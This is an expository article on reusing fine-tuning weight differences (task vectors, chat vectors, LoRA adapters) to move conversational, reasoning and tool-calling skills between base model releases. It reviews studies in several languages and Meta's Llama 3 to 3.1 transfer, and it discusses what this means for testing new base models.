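# Moving agentic fine-tuning from one base model to another by reusing weight differences

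## What a weight difference is and why one might reuse it

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning, a later and usually much smaller round of training, changes them to give the model a new skill. Anyone who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract the earlier set from the later one and add the difference to another model of the same shape, without further training. Since 2023 researchers have used this method to avoid fine-tuning each new model version, first for conversation in new languages and later for tool use and reasoning. It works for some pairs of models and fails for others. If the weight difference adds the skill of an agent, a model that uses software to pursue a task over many steps, testing a newly released model may reveal little about what it can do once somebody has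 added the difference.

### How a model becomes an agent

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The AI lab Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A pretrained model is good at continuing documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions.

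Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model is trained, and it is where a model normally learns to call tools. A tool is ordinary software, such as a search engine or a command line. The developer lists the available tools in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, describes this arrangement. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. An outside program detects the request, runs the tool and pastes the result into the model's input, and then the model writes again. A long task may take a hundred or more such rounds.

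Agentic fine-tuning, the part of post-training that teaches this, usually has two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights so that it produces output similar to a set of finished examples. Reflection kept this step short. An earlier version of the model generated the examples, filters removed the bad ones, and the training mainly served to establish the format of answers and tool calls and to get reasoning started. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

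The second step takes most of the compute. Reflection filtered a pool of several million tasks down to nearly one million. It ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, producing more than 100 million attempts. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and roughly one in fifty took over an hour.

Teams with far less hardware still face a long procedure. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents Amazon's eight-stage recipe for fine-tuning a public base model with 106 billion weights. (A base model is any model that somebody fine-tunes. It is often only pretrained, but it may already follow instructions.) The first stage is supervised training on 9.01 million examples, using 512 chips. Three later stages train agents for general tool use, coding and web search, each using 128 chips. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's final weights,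 so a team that changes base models has to start again from the first stage.

Companies and the open-source community release updated base models "almost monthly", according to *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), and each one makes the post-trained models built on its predecessor outdated. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that redoing this work is a bigger burden for people with specialised models, who must repeat their own fine-tuning on top of everyone else's. They may be unable to if privacy rules or storage limits forced them to delete the training data, as *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) notes.

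### The delta

The shortcut begins with a subtraction. The delta is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the base they started from. It holds one number for every weight in the model and records how far training moved that weight. Real models keep their weights in many large matrices. For a model with a single matrix of four weights, the calculation might look like this:

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.53 & -0.20\\ 0.06 & 0.81\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{old agent}}-\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.50 & -0.20\\ 0.10 & 0.80\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{old base}}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.03 & 0.00\\ -0.04 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{delta}}
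$$

Now the developer releases a new base with slightly different weights. Reusing the delta means adding it, position by position:

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.48 & -0.17\\ 0.12 & 0.79\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{new base}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.03 & 0.00\\ -0.04 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{delta}}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.51 & -0.17\\ 0.08 & 0.80\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{new agent?}}
$$

We call the old base model the source and the new one the target. Training-free transfer means moving a delta to the target without training the target further.

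The question mark is there because the sum can always be computed, even if the result isn't a working model. Reusing the difference assumes, as Lin and colleagues explain, that fine-tuning the new base on the same or similar data would have changed its weights by about the same amounts, so the old changes can stand in for the new ones. In the example, training lowered the bottom-left weight by 0.04 because, given the other three weights, a lower value gave better answers. If those three are only slightly different in the new base, lowering the bottom-left weight by 0.04 probably still helps. But if they now serve different functions, the same change is closer to random damage.

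The calculation needs three sets of weights (old base, old agent and new base) and no training data. For several open-weight families, all three sets are publicly available to download, so someone who did not pay for the training can do the addition. For a closed model, only the developer or somebody who has obtained the weights can do it.

### Task arithmetic

The practice of treating weight changes as things to add and subtract goes back to Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They called the delta a "task vector"; later papers also say "diff vector" or "parameter delta". A vector here is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from the base to the fine-tuned model in a space with one dimension per weight. Their general formula is

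$$
\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\lambda\tau
$$

where θ stands for all the weights of some model, τ for the delta and λ for a scaling factor. With λ = 1 and the original base, the formula simply returns the fine-tuned model. With λ = 0.5 it stops halfway. In practice one tries several values and keeps the one that does best on examples held back for the purpose.

Ilharco and colleagues studied three operations on deltas. Adding several deltas to one base is meant to give a model several skills at once. Subtracting a delta is meant to remove a behaviour, so they fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting delta. The third operation is analogy. If task A relates to task B as C relates to D, then the delta for C plus the delta for B minus the delta for A should work for D, even where training data for D is scarce. Moving a delta to a new release follows the same pattern,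 with the old base relating to the old agent as the new base relates to the new agent.

The formula works with any weights from the same architecture (the same arrangement and sizes of layers), but the experiments mostly combined deltas that shared one pretrained starting point. Later explanations of the method keep to that setting, so they guarantee nothing about applying a delta to a second base. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) attributes the method's success to "weight disentanglement", which means that the deltas for different tasks change the model's behaviour on different inputs and so interfere little with one another. The theoretical analysis in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) also defines its deltas relative to one pretrained model.

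### LoRA, a delta in compressed form

A full delta is as large as the model itself. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, that means about 350 gigabytes for every fine-tuned variant. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed training a much smaller change from the outset. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix W and learns only an addition to it:

$$
W' = W + BA
$$

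If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and only r columns, while A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the sum is well defined. The number r is the rank, and the smallest case shows what it means:

$$
BA=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.01 & 0.03\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.02 & 0.06\\0.01 & 0.03\end{pmatrix}
$$

The bottom row is half the top row. In a rank-1 change, every row is a multiple of one pattern, and in a rank-16 change, every row is a mixture of 16 patterns. Because of this restriction, a rank-16 change to a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix takes 65,536 numbers, whereas a full change takes about 4.2 million. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning needs only a few such patterns, even in a very large matrix.

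Training starts with B at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like its base. After training, one can keep B and A as a separate small file, called a LoRA adapter, or multiply them and add the product to the weights. Subtracting the product restores the base. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalised models on phones, gives the size of an adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model with 1.7 billion weights. At rank 16, an adapter covering all the main matrices in the model's layers holds 17.4 million numbers, about a hundredth as many, and takes up 35 megabytes.

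With this restriction, LoRA often does worse than full fine-tuning, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes in its summary of the method, although it also tends to disturb less of what the model learned in pretraining. Moving a skill between models raises the same difficulty with either form. An adapter is also a delta that training fitted to one particular W, and reusing it on another model means adding it to a different W.

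### Four ways a base model can change

How different the new W is depends on what the developer did to produce it.

| Kind of change | What the developer does | Example | Can one add the old delta? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh | Trains the existing weights further and ships them as a new version | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Trains the existing weights on a large body of new text | Llama 2, from Meta, trained further on Traditional Chinese | Yes, if the vocabulary stays the same |
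| Fresh pretraining run | Keeps the architecture but trains a new set of weights from the beginning | An image model retrained on a larger collection | Yes |
| Generation change | Alters the layers, their dimensions or the vocabulary | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Only where individual matrices still match |

The first two rows are not sharply separated. Both start from the old weights, and they differ mainly in how much new material the model takes in and how far that material is from the old. The Traditional Chinese example comes from *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which added a delta for conversation to a model after training the model on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text. Vocabulary matters because a model stores a matrix with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Adding tokens creates new rows that the old delta does not cover.

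If the new base model comes from a fresh pretraining run, its matrices can have the same shapes as the old model's, so adding the delta produces no error message. But the same function may be in a different place in the new model. For example, a unit that responds to file names might be at position 12 of a layer in one model and position 900 in the other. The delta is added by position, so the change meant for that unit would be applied to a different one. A model's published configuration doesn't help to detect this, because it lists layers and sizes, which would be the same after a refresh and after a complete retraining.

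The obstacle is plainer between model generations, because a weight difference cannot be added to a matrix of a different size or to one that no longer exists. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 layers and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and 18 of its layers use a different kind of attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to one another). In *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) identify a second problem. Even if the matrices were resized to fit, the two models would not share a system of internal coordinates.

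A new generation can still share some weights with the previous one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Upstage copied the token embeddings, the normalization layers and most of the attention weights in 12 layers from the previous generation, then pretrained the whole model at full scale. An old delta would fit the copied matrices but could not be applied to many of the others, and even the copied ones have changed over a great deal of training.

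### The question

Suppose a regulator or the developer tests each new base model before release and finds it tool-like. It responds to a prompt and stops, and it gets little done even with a search engine and a command line. ("Tool-like" here means the opposite of agentic and doesn't refer to the tools that agents call.) Somebody else still has an agentic delta from the previous release. Can that person turn the new base into an agent by adding the delta to its weights, in a single pass of addition?

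If the addition works, a certificate based on testing the bare release would be weak evidence about what its users will run a day later. If it fails, anyone who wants an agent has to train again, though perhaps with less training than the first time. Whether it works may well differ across the four kinds of change.

Two things complicate the test. First, calling a model "only pretrained" no longer rules out earlier training on agentic tasks. Before any post-training, Reflection put Beam through a middle stage that included terminal tasks and examples of working through a code repository over several steps. A base like that may need only a small change to become an agent, which would make success with an old delta easier to achieve and less reassuring. Second, success has to mean more than using the right format for tool calls. Reflection taught that format in a short supervised step and spent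 weeks of reinforcement learning on finishing tasks, so the new base should count as an agent only if it can finish tasks too.

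## Chat vectors: giving conversation skills to models retrained in another language

Conversation was the first skill that researchers moved to a different base model by this arithmetic, because developers working in languages other than English needed it. In 2023 they could download Llama 2 and train it further on text in their own language, but the resulting model, though fluent, could only continue documents. Meta had also released Llama 2 Chat, which follows instructions and declines harmful requests but tends to answer in English. Meta had trained it with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training favours the answers that the second model rates highly. Repeating this in Chinese or Korean would have required new human judgements in each language.

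Huang and colleagues replaced the repetition with a subtraction and an addition. They trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on their Traditional Chinese corpus, then computed the delta between Llama 2 Chat and the original Llama 2, which they named the chat vector, and added it to the Chinese model:

$$
\tau=\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{Chinese}}+\tau
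$$

### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues also tried the usual alternative, fine-tuning the Chinese model on Chinese examples, using about 80,000 prompts and responses that they had GPT-4 generate. In a third version, they added the chat vector after this fine-tuning. For a fourth, they started from Llama 2 Chat, trained it on the Chinese text, and then fine-tuned it.

The test of instruction following was the Vicuna benchmark, 80 open-ended questions that GPT-4 translated into Chinese. GPT-4 also scored the answers against its own, which counted as ten out of ten. To test toxicity, the models continued about 2,200 opening passages, many chosen to provoke abuse, and an automatic classifier rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. For safety, GPT-3.5 judged the responses to 200 prompts in each of seven categories, two of which are reported here.

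| Route to a Chinese chat model | Vicuna score | Average toxicity | Unsafe answers, insult prompts | Unsafe answers, crime prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text, then fine-tuning | 6.13 | 0.09 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Chinese text, plus chat vector | 7.03 | 0.07 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Chinese text, then fine-tuning, plus chat vector | 7.37 | – | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese text and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 0.08 | 13.0% | 14.5% |

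Adding the chat vector alone beat fine-tuning alone, and doing both worked best. The margin on safety is large because the 80,000 examples taught the model to answer but did little to teach it when to refuse. The model in the last row was made with the same ingredients as the one in the third, in a different order, and scored worse on every measure they share. Training Llama 2 Chat on a great deal of new text seems to have erased some of its chat training, a loss avoided by adding the chat vector at the end. A smaller test with 7-billion-weight models gave a similar result. After Chinese training and fine-tuning, the model scored 1.64 on the English questions, while the version with the chat vector scored 7.04, not far below Llama 2 Chat's 7.91.

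These comparisons cover only methods that need few resources. Huang and colleagues could not run Meta's full procedure in Chinese because Meta had not released the data, and they used no human raters. Their evidence on longer conversations is even weaker, since it comes from one dialogue in which the user told the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt". When the user later asked for the phrase, the fine-tuned model with the chat vector produced it, but the model derived from Llama 2 Chat did not. None of the fine-tuning examples had more than one exchange, so the ability probably came from the chat vector, but one dialogue can't show how reliable it was.

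The method also worked for Korean, where a Llama 2 model with the chat vector scored 6.08, compared with 4.15 for a fine-tuned one. It worked with Mistral 7B too. Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model derived from Mistral 7B, scored 7.77 with Mistral's chat vector, while its developers' own chat version scored 7.34. Breeze and Mistral have different vocabularies, so Huang and colleagues left out the two matrices that depend on vocabulary size and added the rest of the chat vector.

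### Why this is the easiest setting

In all these cases the target descends directly from the source. Write δ for the change that the Chinese text made to Llama 2's weights. The Chinese model is then the base plus δ, and the sum becomes

$$
\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\delta+\tau
$$

Both changes start from the same weights, as they did in most of Ilharco and colleagues' tests of their arithmetic. A unit at position 12 of a layer before either round of training very probably still does the same job there after both, so τ changes the units it was meant to change, but δ and τ can push the same weights in different directions. A refresh has the same form if δ stands for whatever the developer changed between releases, though a developer's δ may be larger than the one produced by training on a few billion tokens of Chinese, and may already contain some of the skill in τ.

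Since the order of addition makes no difference, the result is the same as adding the Chinese delta to Llama 2 Chat. Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) built on this reading in *Merge and Conquer*. They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 base models on Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, and merged each result with the developer's own chat model. They aimed to do the language training once and merge it again whenever a stronger chat version of the same base comes out. The reusable part here is the language, and the developer supplies the new behaviour, but this saves training in the same way as reapplying an agentic delta to each release.

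### Answers in the wrong language, and the scaling factor

Models merged with the chat vector often replied in English to questions asked in Chinese. The Traditional Chinese model with the chat vector alone answered 92.5% of the Vicuna questions in Chinese but only 62.6% of the safety prompts. For Chinese-LLaMA, another team's Chinese version of Llama, the figures were 65.0% and 20.9%. Presumably Llama 2 Chat had learned to answer in English, and subtracting the weights can't separate that from the rest of what it learned. Some of the good safety results therefore come from English refusals, as when a user asked in Chinese where to get drugs and the Traditional Chinese model declined in English.

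Huang and colleagues' remedy was to multiply the chat vector by 0.5 before adding it. The multiplier is the scaling factor λ from the general formula of task arithmetic. At 0 it leaves the target as it was, and above 1 it moves the weights further than the original training did. With Chinese-LLaMA the result depended on whether the model had already had some fine-tuning of its own:

| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | λ | Vicuna score | Vicuna answers in Chinese | Unsafe answers, insult prompts |
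|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 1 | 7.07 | 65.0% | 2.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 0.5 | 4.61 | 100% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 7.58 | 100% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 7.86 | 66.3% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.5 | 7.89 | 100% | 1.5% |

Half the chat vector was enough for the fine-tuned model, which could already follow instructions in Chinese. The model without fine-tuning could get that skill only from the chat vector, and at half strength it lost much of its helpfulness and most of its caution. This is not a general rule, because Breeze, which also had no chat training, scored 7.77 with λ at 0.5.

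Too large a value breaks the model altogether. When Valero and colleagues varied the multiplier on the language delta, values from 0.5 to just under 1 usually worked well, and the models collapsed from about 1.5 upwards. They also compared adding a delta with averaging the two models' weights. Averaging a language model and a chat model in shares of w and 1 − w gives

$$
w(\theta_{\text{base}}+\delta)+(1-w)(\theta_{\text{base}}+\tau)=\theta_{\text{base}}+w\,\delta+(1-w)\,\tau
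$$

so more of the language always means less of the chat training, whereas addition can keep both at full strength. The difference showed up on IFEval, a test of whether a reply obeys checkable instructions such as including a keyword or avoiding commas. For Qwen3 8B, accuracy over the four languages was 58.2% with averaging and 72.7% with addition, against about 71% for the unmodified chat model. For Llama 3.1 8B the two methods came out nearly level at around 46%, some eight points below the original. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs*, consider the conflict between keeping old abilities and learning the new language a basic flaw of such merging. The Qwen3 result suggests that it is sometimes avoidable.

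### From Basque to Cantonese

Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, added the delta of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version, to a Llama 3.1 that had further training on 531 million words of Basque. The released model's Hugging Face page, *Llama-eus-8B-DIPLomA*, lists a scaling factor of 1.0. Unlike the first study, this one included human judgement, by native speakers. They accepted 69 of the merged model's answers to 100 Basque instructions, compared with 15 from Meta's chat model and 42 from the Basque-trained Llama after fine-tuning on a mixture that included 261,000 translated examples. Safety carried over less completely. With GPT-4o as the judge, the merged model responded safely to 62 of 100 harmful requests in Basque and to 94 in English.

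The most recent case is *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens of Cantonese and Hong Kong material and added full-strength chat vectors from Qwen3 models that reason before answering. On a benchmark of Hong Kong knowledge and language, the 8-billion-weight model scored 69.5, two points above Alibaba's own version, and the 30-billion-weight model scored 74.4, two points below. The smaller model still reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as its donor did, and so wrote one character for two different Cantonese words. To correct the reasoning language, Cheng and colleagues ran three more stages of training, which took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. Both final models reason in Cantonese but score lower on the benchmark than the merged models they started from, the smaller by 6.7 points and the larger by 1.2.

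### Estonian: a chat vector on top of post-training

In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of Estonian, English, code and mathematics, fine-tuned it on 766,000 instruction pairs, and adjusted it further with an English human-preference dataset. As the final step, they added the chat vector from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, leaving out the embedding layer (the matrix that holds a row for each token). They got the best results with λ at 0.5, the value that had also suited the fine-tuned Chinese-LLaMA.

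| Test | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | EstLLM before the addition | EstLLM after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Estonian | 38.0 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Average of nine Estonian tests | 51.0 | 57.6 | 63.9 |
| IFEval, English | 81.1 | 75.3 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), English | 77.1 | 72.0 | 77.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), English | 52.4 | 36.6 | 36.4 |

It isn't surprising that adding the delta restored English skills, because it came from a model that had them. The Estonian gain is more surprising, because Meta's chat model is poor at Estonian, yet its delta raised the Estonian IFEval score by almost ten points. Dorkin and colleagues suggest that the delta holds patterns of instruction following and reasoning that don't depend on the language. If that is right, it helps the case for reuse, since skills that transfer to a model retrained in another language may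 also transfer to a different release. But the recovery was incomplete, and the loss on TruthfulQA remained.

They repeated the experiment with Apertus 8B, a more multilingual base, and its own chat vector. Its Estonian IFEval score rose from 46.7 to 56.1. Its English score rose from 66.4 to 71.0, still below the original chat model's 78.1.

Seventy-four students who compared pairs of two-turn conversations in Estonian also significantly preferred the version with the chat vector on every criterion, including whether it followed successive instructions. The gap was small, 1384 points to 1376, on a public site where visitors vote between anonymous answers. Dorkin and colleagues ran no safety tests, and they warn against assuming that the original model's safety transferred.

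### Japanese: moving a reasoning delta

A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer that ability with the same weight arithmetic. They subtracted the weights of Qwen-32B from those of s1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions, and added the delta to EZO, a Japanese model from the same Qwen family. They tested on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school mathematics competition, in both Japanese translation and English.

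| Model | Correct in Japanese (of 30) | Correct in English (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| EZO, λ = 0 | 4 | 7 |
| EZO, λ = 0.25 | 6 | 8 |
| EZO, λ = 0.5 | 7 | 13 |
| EZO, λ = 0.75 | 10 | 15 |
| EZO, λ = 1 | 10 | 16 |
| s1-32B itself | 9 | 14 |

Scores rose steadily with λ, as expected if the delta carried the skill, and at full strength EZO slightly outscored the donor. But Oguchi and colleagues ran each test only once, so a lead of one or two problems could be luck. They also counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and a model that writes pages of working mentions many such numbers, so this marking favours models with more of the reasoning delta. The gain from 7 to 16 in English is probably too large to be explained by the marking alone, but stricter marking would be needed to determine how much of it is real.

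### No test of acting

None of these experiments gave a merged model tools or a task that required many steps. The longest scored conversations had two user turns. IFEval scores single replies, and AIME scores one final number in a single response. Sarasua and colleagues mention that post-training of this kind often includes tool use, so some of the deltas may have contained abilities that were not tested. If the Basque and Estonian models gained any ability to call tools, these evaluations would not have detected it. Work that moved a delta from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 did test tool calling.

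A high score on single replies is also weak evidence of how a model will do on long tasks, where small faults add up. Most of the points the larger Cantonese model lost were on an English knowledge test, in which around 4% of its responses had trouble ending. That may lower a chat model's score by a few points, but if an agent ran the same risk independently in each of 100 rounds, it would get through all of them less than 2% of the time.

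## Llama 3 to Llama 3.1: moving post-training and tool calling to a new release

In the language experiments, the people who retrained the target published what they had done, so nobody had to guess how it was related to the source. A developer's own new release is less transparent. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, each as a pretrained base and as an Instruct version that Meta had post-trained to follow instructions. Both releases include models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, known as 8B and 70B. Cao and colleagues, who work at Meta, added the April post-training to the July base:

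$$
\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{3.1 base}}+\left(\theta_{\text{3 Instruct}}-\theta_{\text{3 base}}\right)
$$

ParamΔ adds the difference between the post-trained and base Llama 3 weights to the Llama 3.1 base model. That difference contains all the changes made by several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Meta also post-trained Llama 3.1 in the ordinary way, so the result can be compared with an official model. The first chat-vector experiments had no such comparison.

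### How closely the two bases are related

How far the result generalises depends on whether Meta trained Llama 3.1 onward from Llama 3 or started again, which Meta does not say in its model cards (the descriptions published alongside the weights). In its *Llama 3.1 8B* card, Meta reports about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1.46 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). For Llama 3 8B, it reports over 15 trillion tokens and 1.3 million GPU-hours. The extra 12% of GPU-hours could come from further training on top of the old weights, if the new total includes the old hours. It could equally mean that a complete new run took slightly more GPU-hours than the last one.

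*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on Llama 3.1, describes pretraining on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, followed by a stage that extends the limit to 128,000. Llama 3 has the 8,000-token limit, so Meta may have made Llama 3.1 by taking the Llama 3 weights and adding the later stage. That stage can't have been the only change to the 8B model, because the training data for Llama 3.1 8B ends in December 2023, nine months later than the data for Llama 3 8B. The two versions still perform similarly, with their base models never more than four points apart at either size on the eleven tests for which Meta reports both.

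The deltas provide better evidence of how the two bases are related. Cao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pairs of deltas, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The deltas of Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct were notably similar. The delta of a third model, which DeepSeek had trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base to imitate its reasoning model R1, was almost at right angles to both. Cao and colleagues attributed the similarity to shared post-training data. But shared data would hardly be enough if the two bases had come from separate pretraining runs, because the changes would then not line up. Llama 3.1 therefore very probably descends from Llama 3, through a refresh or continued pretraining. The results below are evidence about releases made in that way, and they provide little evidence about models pretrained from scratch.

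### Tool calling on the new base

Two of the twelve benchmarks that Cao and colleagues used test tool calling. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, gives a model a user's request and descriptions of one or more functions, each with a name and a list of arguments. The model must write the right call or calls or, in some items, recognise that none of the functions fits. A program checks the name and the arguments, or runs the call. API-Bank uses conversations between a user and an assistant that has tools such as a calendar. The model writes the assistant's next call, and the benchmark compares it with the correct one. In some items the model must first search for a suitable tool.

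| Benchmark and size | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base plus Llama 3 delta | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 8B | – | 60.1 | – | 60.9 | 67.9 |
| BFCL, 70B | – | 76.8 | – | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| API-Bank, 8B | 25.3 | 48.9 | 24.8 | 51.9 | 82.1 |
| API-Bank, 70B | 37.9 | 85.2 | 13.3 | 82.9 | 90.0 |

The effect is clearest in the larger model. Its Llama 3.1 base scored 13.3 on API-Bank, and adding the weight difference from Llama 3 raised the score to 82.9. A tester who saw only the base score might have concluded that the new release was worse with tools than the old one.

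In every row, the model with the moved delta scores within about three points of the old Instruct model. On API-Bank, that leaves the 8B model 30 points behind the official Llama 3.1 Instruct. The delta contains only the changes that training made to Llama 3 up to April 2024, so adding it can't provide anything from the different post-training recipe that Meta later developed for Llama 3.1. Meta used public instruction data for both releases, but added over 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3 and more than 25 million synthetic examples for Llama 3.1. The 70B model shows the same pattern on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scored 50.0 as Llama 3 Instruct and 49.8 after the transfer, while Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 66.2.

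The 70B Llama 3 Instruct scored 85.2 on API-Bank, even though a table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists tool use as a feature of the Llama 3.1 Instruct models and not the Llama 3 ones. Presumably a large model that follows instructions well can write a correct call if the prompt describes the format. A small model is less able to do this, which would explain why Meta's newer training helped the 8B model so much more. If so, the experiment mostly moved a general ability to follow instructions, and it is weaker evidence about moving a delta from dedicated tool training.

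The BFCL figures are also uncertain. Cao and colleagues list Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at 77.9 in one table and 75.7 in another, while Meta reports 84.8. For the 8B model, Cao and colleagues found 67.9 and Meta reports 76.1. Different benchmark versions or prompts may explain these differences. A gap of 0.2 points between the model with the moved delta and the official model is therefore too small to be meaningful, and the 8B model's shortfall may be larger than seven points.

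### What the 95% figure measures

Cao and colleagues report that the 70B model with the moved delta reaches about 95% of the official model's performance on average. Its twelve scores add up to 94.8% of the official model's total, which agrees with that figure. But the old Llama 3 Instruct reaches 95.2%, so moving to the new base brought no overall improvement on these tests at 70B. At 8B, the total rose slightly, from 88.8% to 90.3% of the official model's.

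The 95% therefore mainly reflects how much better Meta's second round of post-training was than its first, and it would have been about the same if Meta had never changed the base model. A user might still want the new base for its longer input limit or more recent knowledge, which the twelve benchmarks were not designed to test. The benchmarks do include MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, on which the 70B model scored 84.1 both before and after the move.

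None of this is a reason to avoid using the transfer to make an agent. Anyone who wants to give a base model the skills of last year's agent will be satisfied if the new model matches that agent.

### Predicting the score in advance

If a delta always added the same amount of skill, one could work out the result of a transfer without running the new model. Cao and colleagues propose such a formula, in which *f* is a model's score on a test:

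$$
f(\text{new base}+\text{delta})\approx f(\text{new base})+f(\text{old Instruct})-f(\text{old base})
$$

Cao and colleagues compared the predicted scores with the real ones on more than 500 measures for each model size. The predictions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the real scores (R²), and a line fitted through the points had a slope of 98%. They call this slope the coefficient of transfer efficiency and conclude that the addition loses only about 2% of what the model learned in post-training.

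The formula does badly on the test that matters most here. For the 70B model on API-Bank, it predicts 13.3 + 85.2 − 37.9 = 60.6, and the real score was 82.9. In several cases a cruder rule, that the new model will score the same as the old Instruct model, comes much closer:

| 70B model | Predicted by the formula | Old Instruct score | Real score after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | 60.6 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
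| MATH | 38.7 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MGSM | 93.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 81.7 |

Over all twelve tests at this size, the cruder rule is never wrong by more than 2.4 points.

The formula fails because it treats a base model's score as a measure of skill. A base model that has only learned to continue documents often gets no credit because it answers in the wrong form or keeps writing after the answer. On GSM8K, the 8B Llama 3.1 base scored 50.0 and the 70B base scored 1.3. The larger model can't be that much worse at arithmetic, and it scored 92.3 with the delta added. The fall from 37.9 to 13.3 on API-Bank between the two 70B bases probably also reflects how they formatted their answers. The formula's prediction includes this fall as if it were lost skill, but post-training removes the difference by teaching the expected form. The formula works on MMLU,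 where the base models could already give answers that the scoring program recognised.

R² can still be above 99% because some tests are much easier than others. The real scores are therefore spread over a wide range, and any rule that separates easy tests from hard ones will account for most of the variation. The old Instruct score does that by itself, and where the two bases score about the same, their terms in the formula cancel and leave only that score. The good fit is evidence that the old skills survive the move, but not that improvements in the base are added on top of them, as the formula implies.

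### Changing the strength, and moving a specialist's delta

Cao and colleagues also multiplied the Llama 3 delta by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 before adding it to Llama 3.1. The models gave sensible answers throughout, and scores changed gradually, usually peaking near 1.0. Someone without a set of test questions could therefore add the delta at full strength and expect to be near the best setting. The choice of factor mattered more for the language deltas of Valero and colleagues, whose models collapsed at factors of about 1.5 and above.

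A company with its own specialised model has a different problem, because the developer of the base won't redo the company's fine-tuning. To imitate this case, Cao and colleagues took Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which a community group had fine-tuned for medicine, and subtracted the Llama 3 base from it. They added the resulting delta to Llama 3.1 8B. In another version, they combined half of the medical delta with half of Meta's own Llama 3.1 delta:

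$$
\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{3.1 base}}+0.5\,\tau_{\text{medical}}+0.5\,\tau_{\text{3.1 Instruct}}
$$

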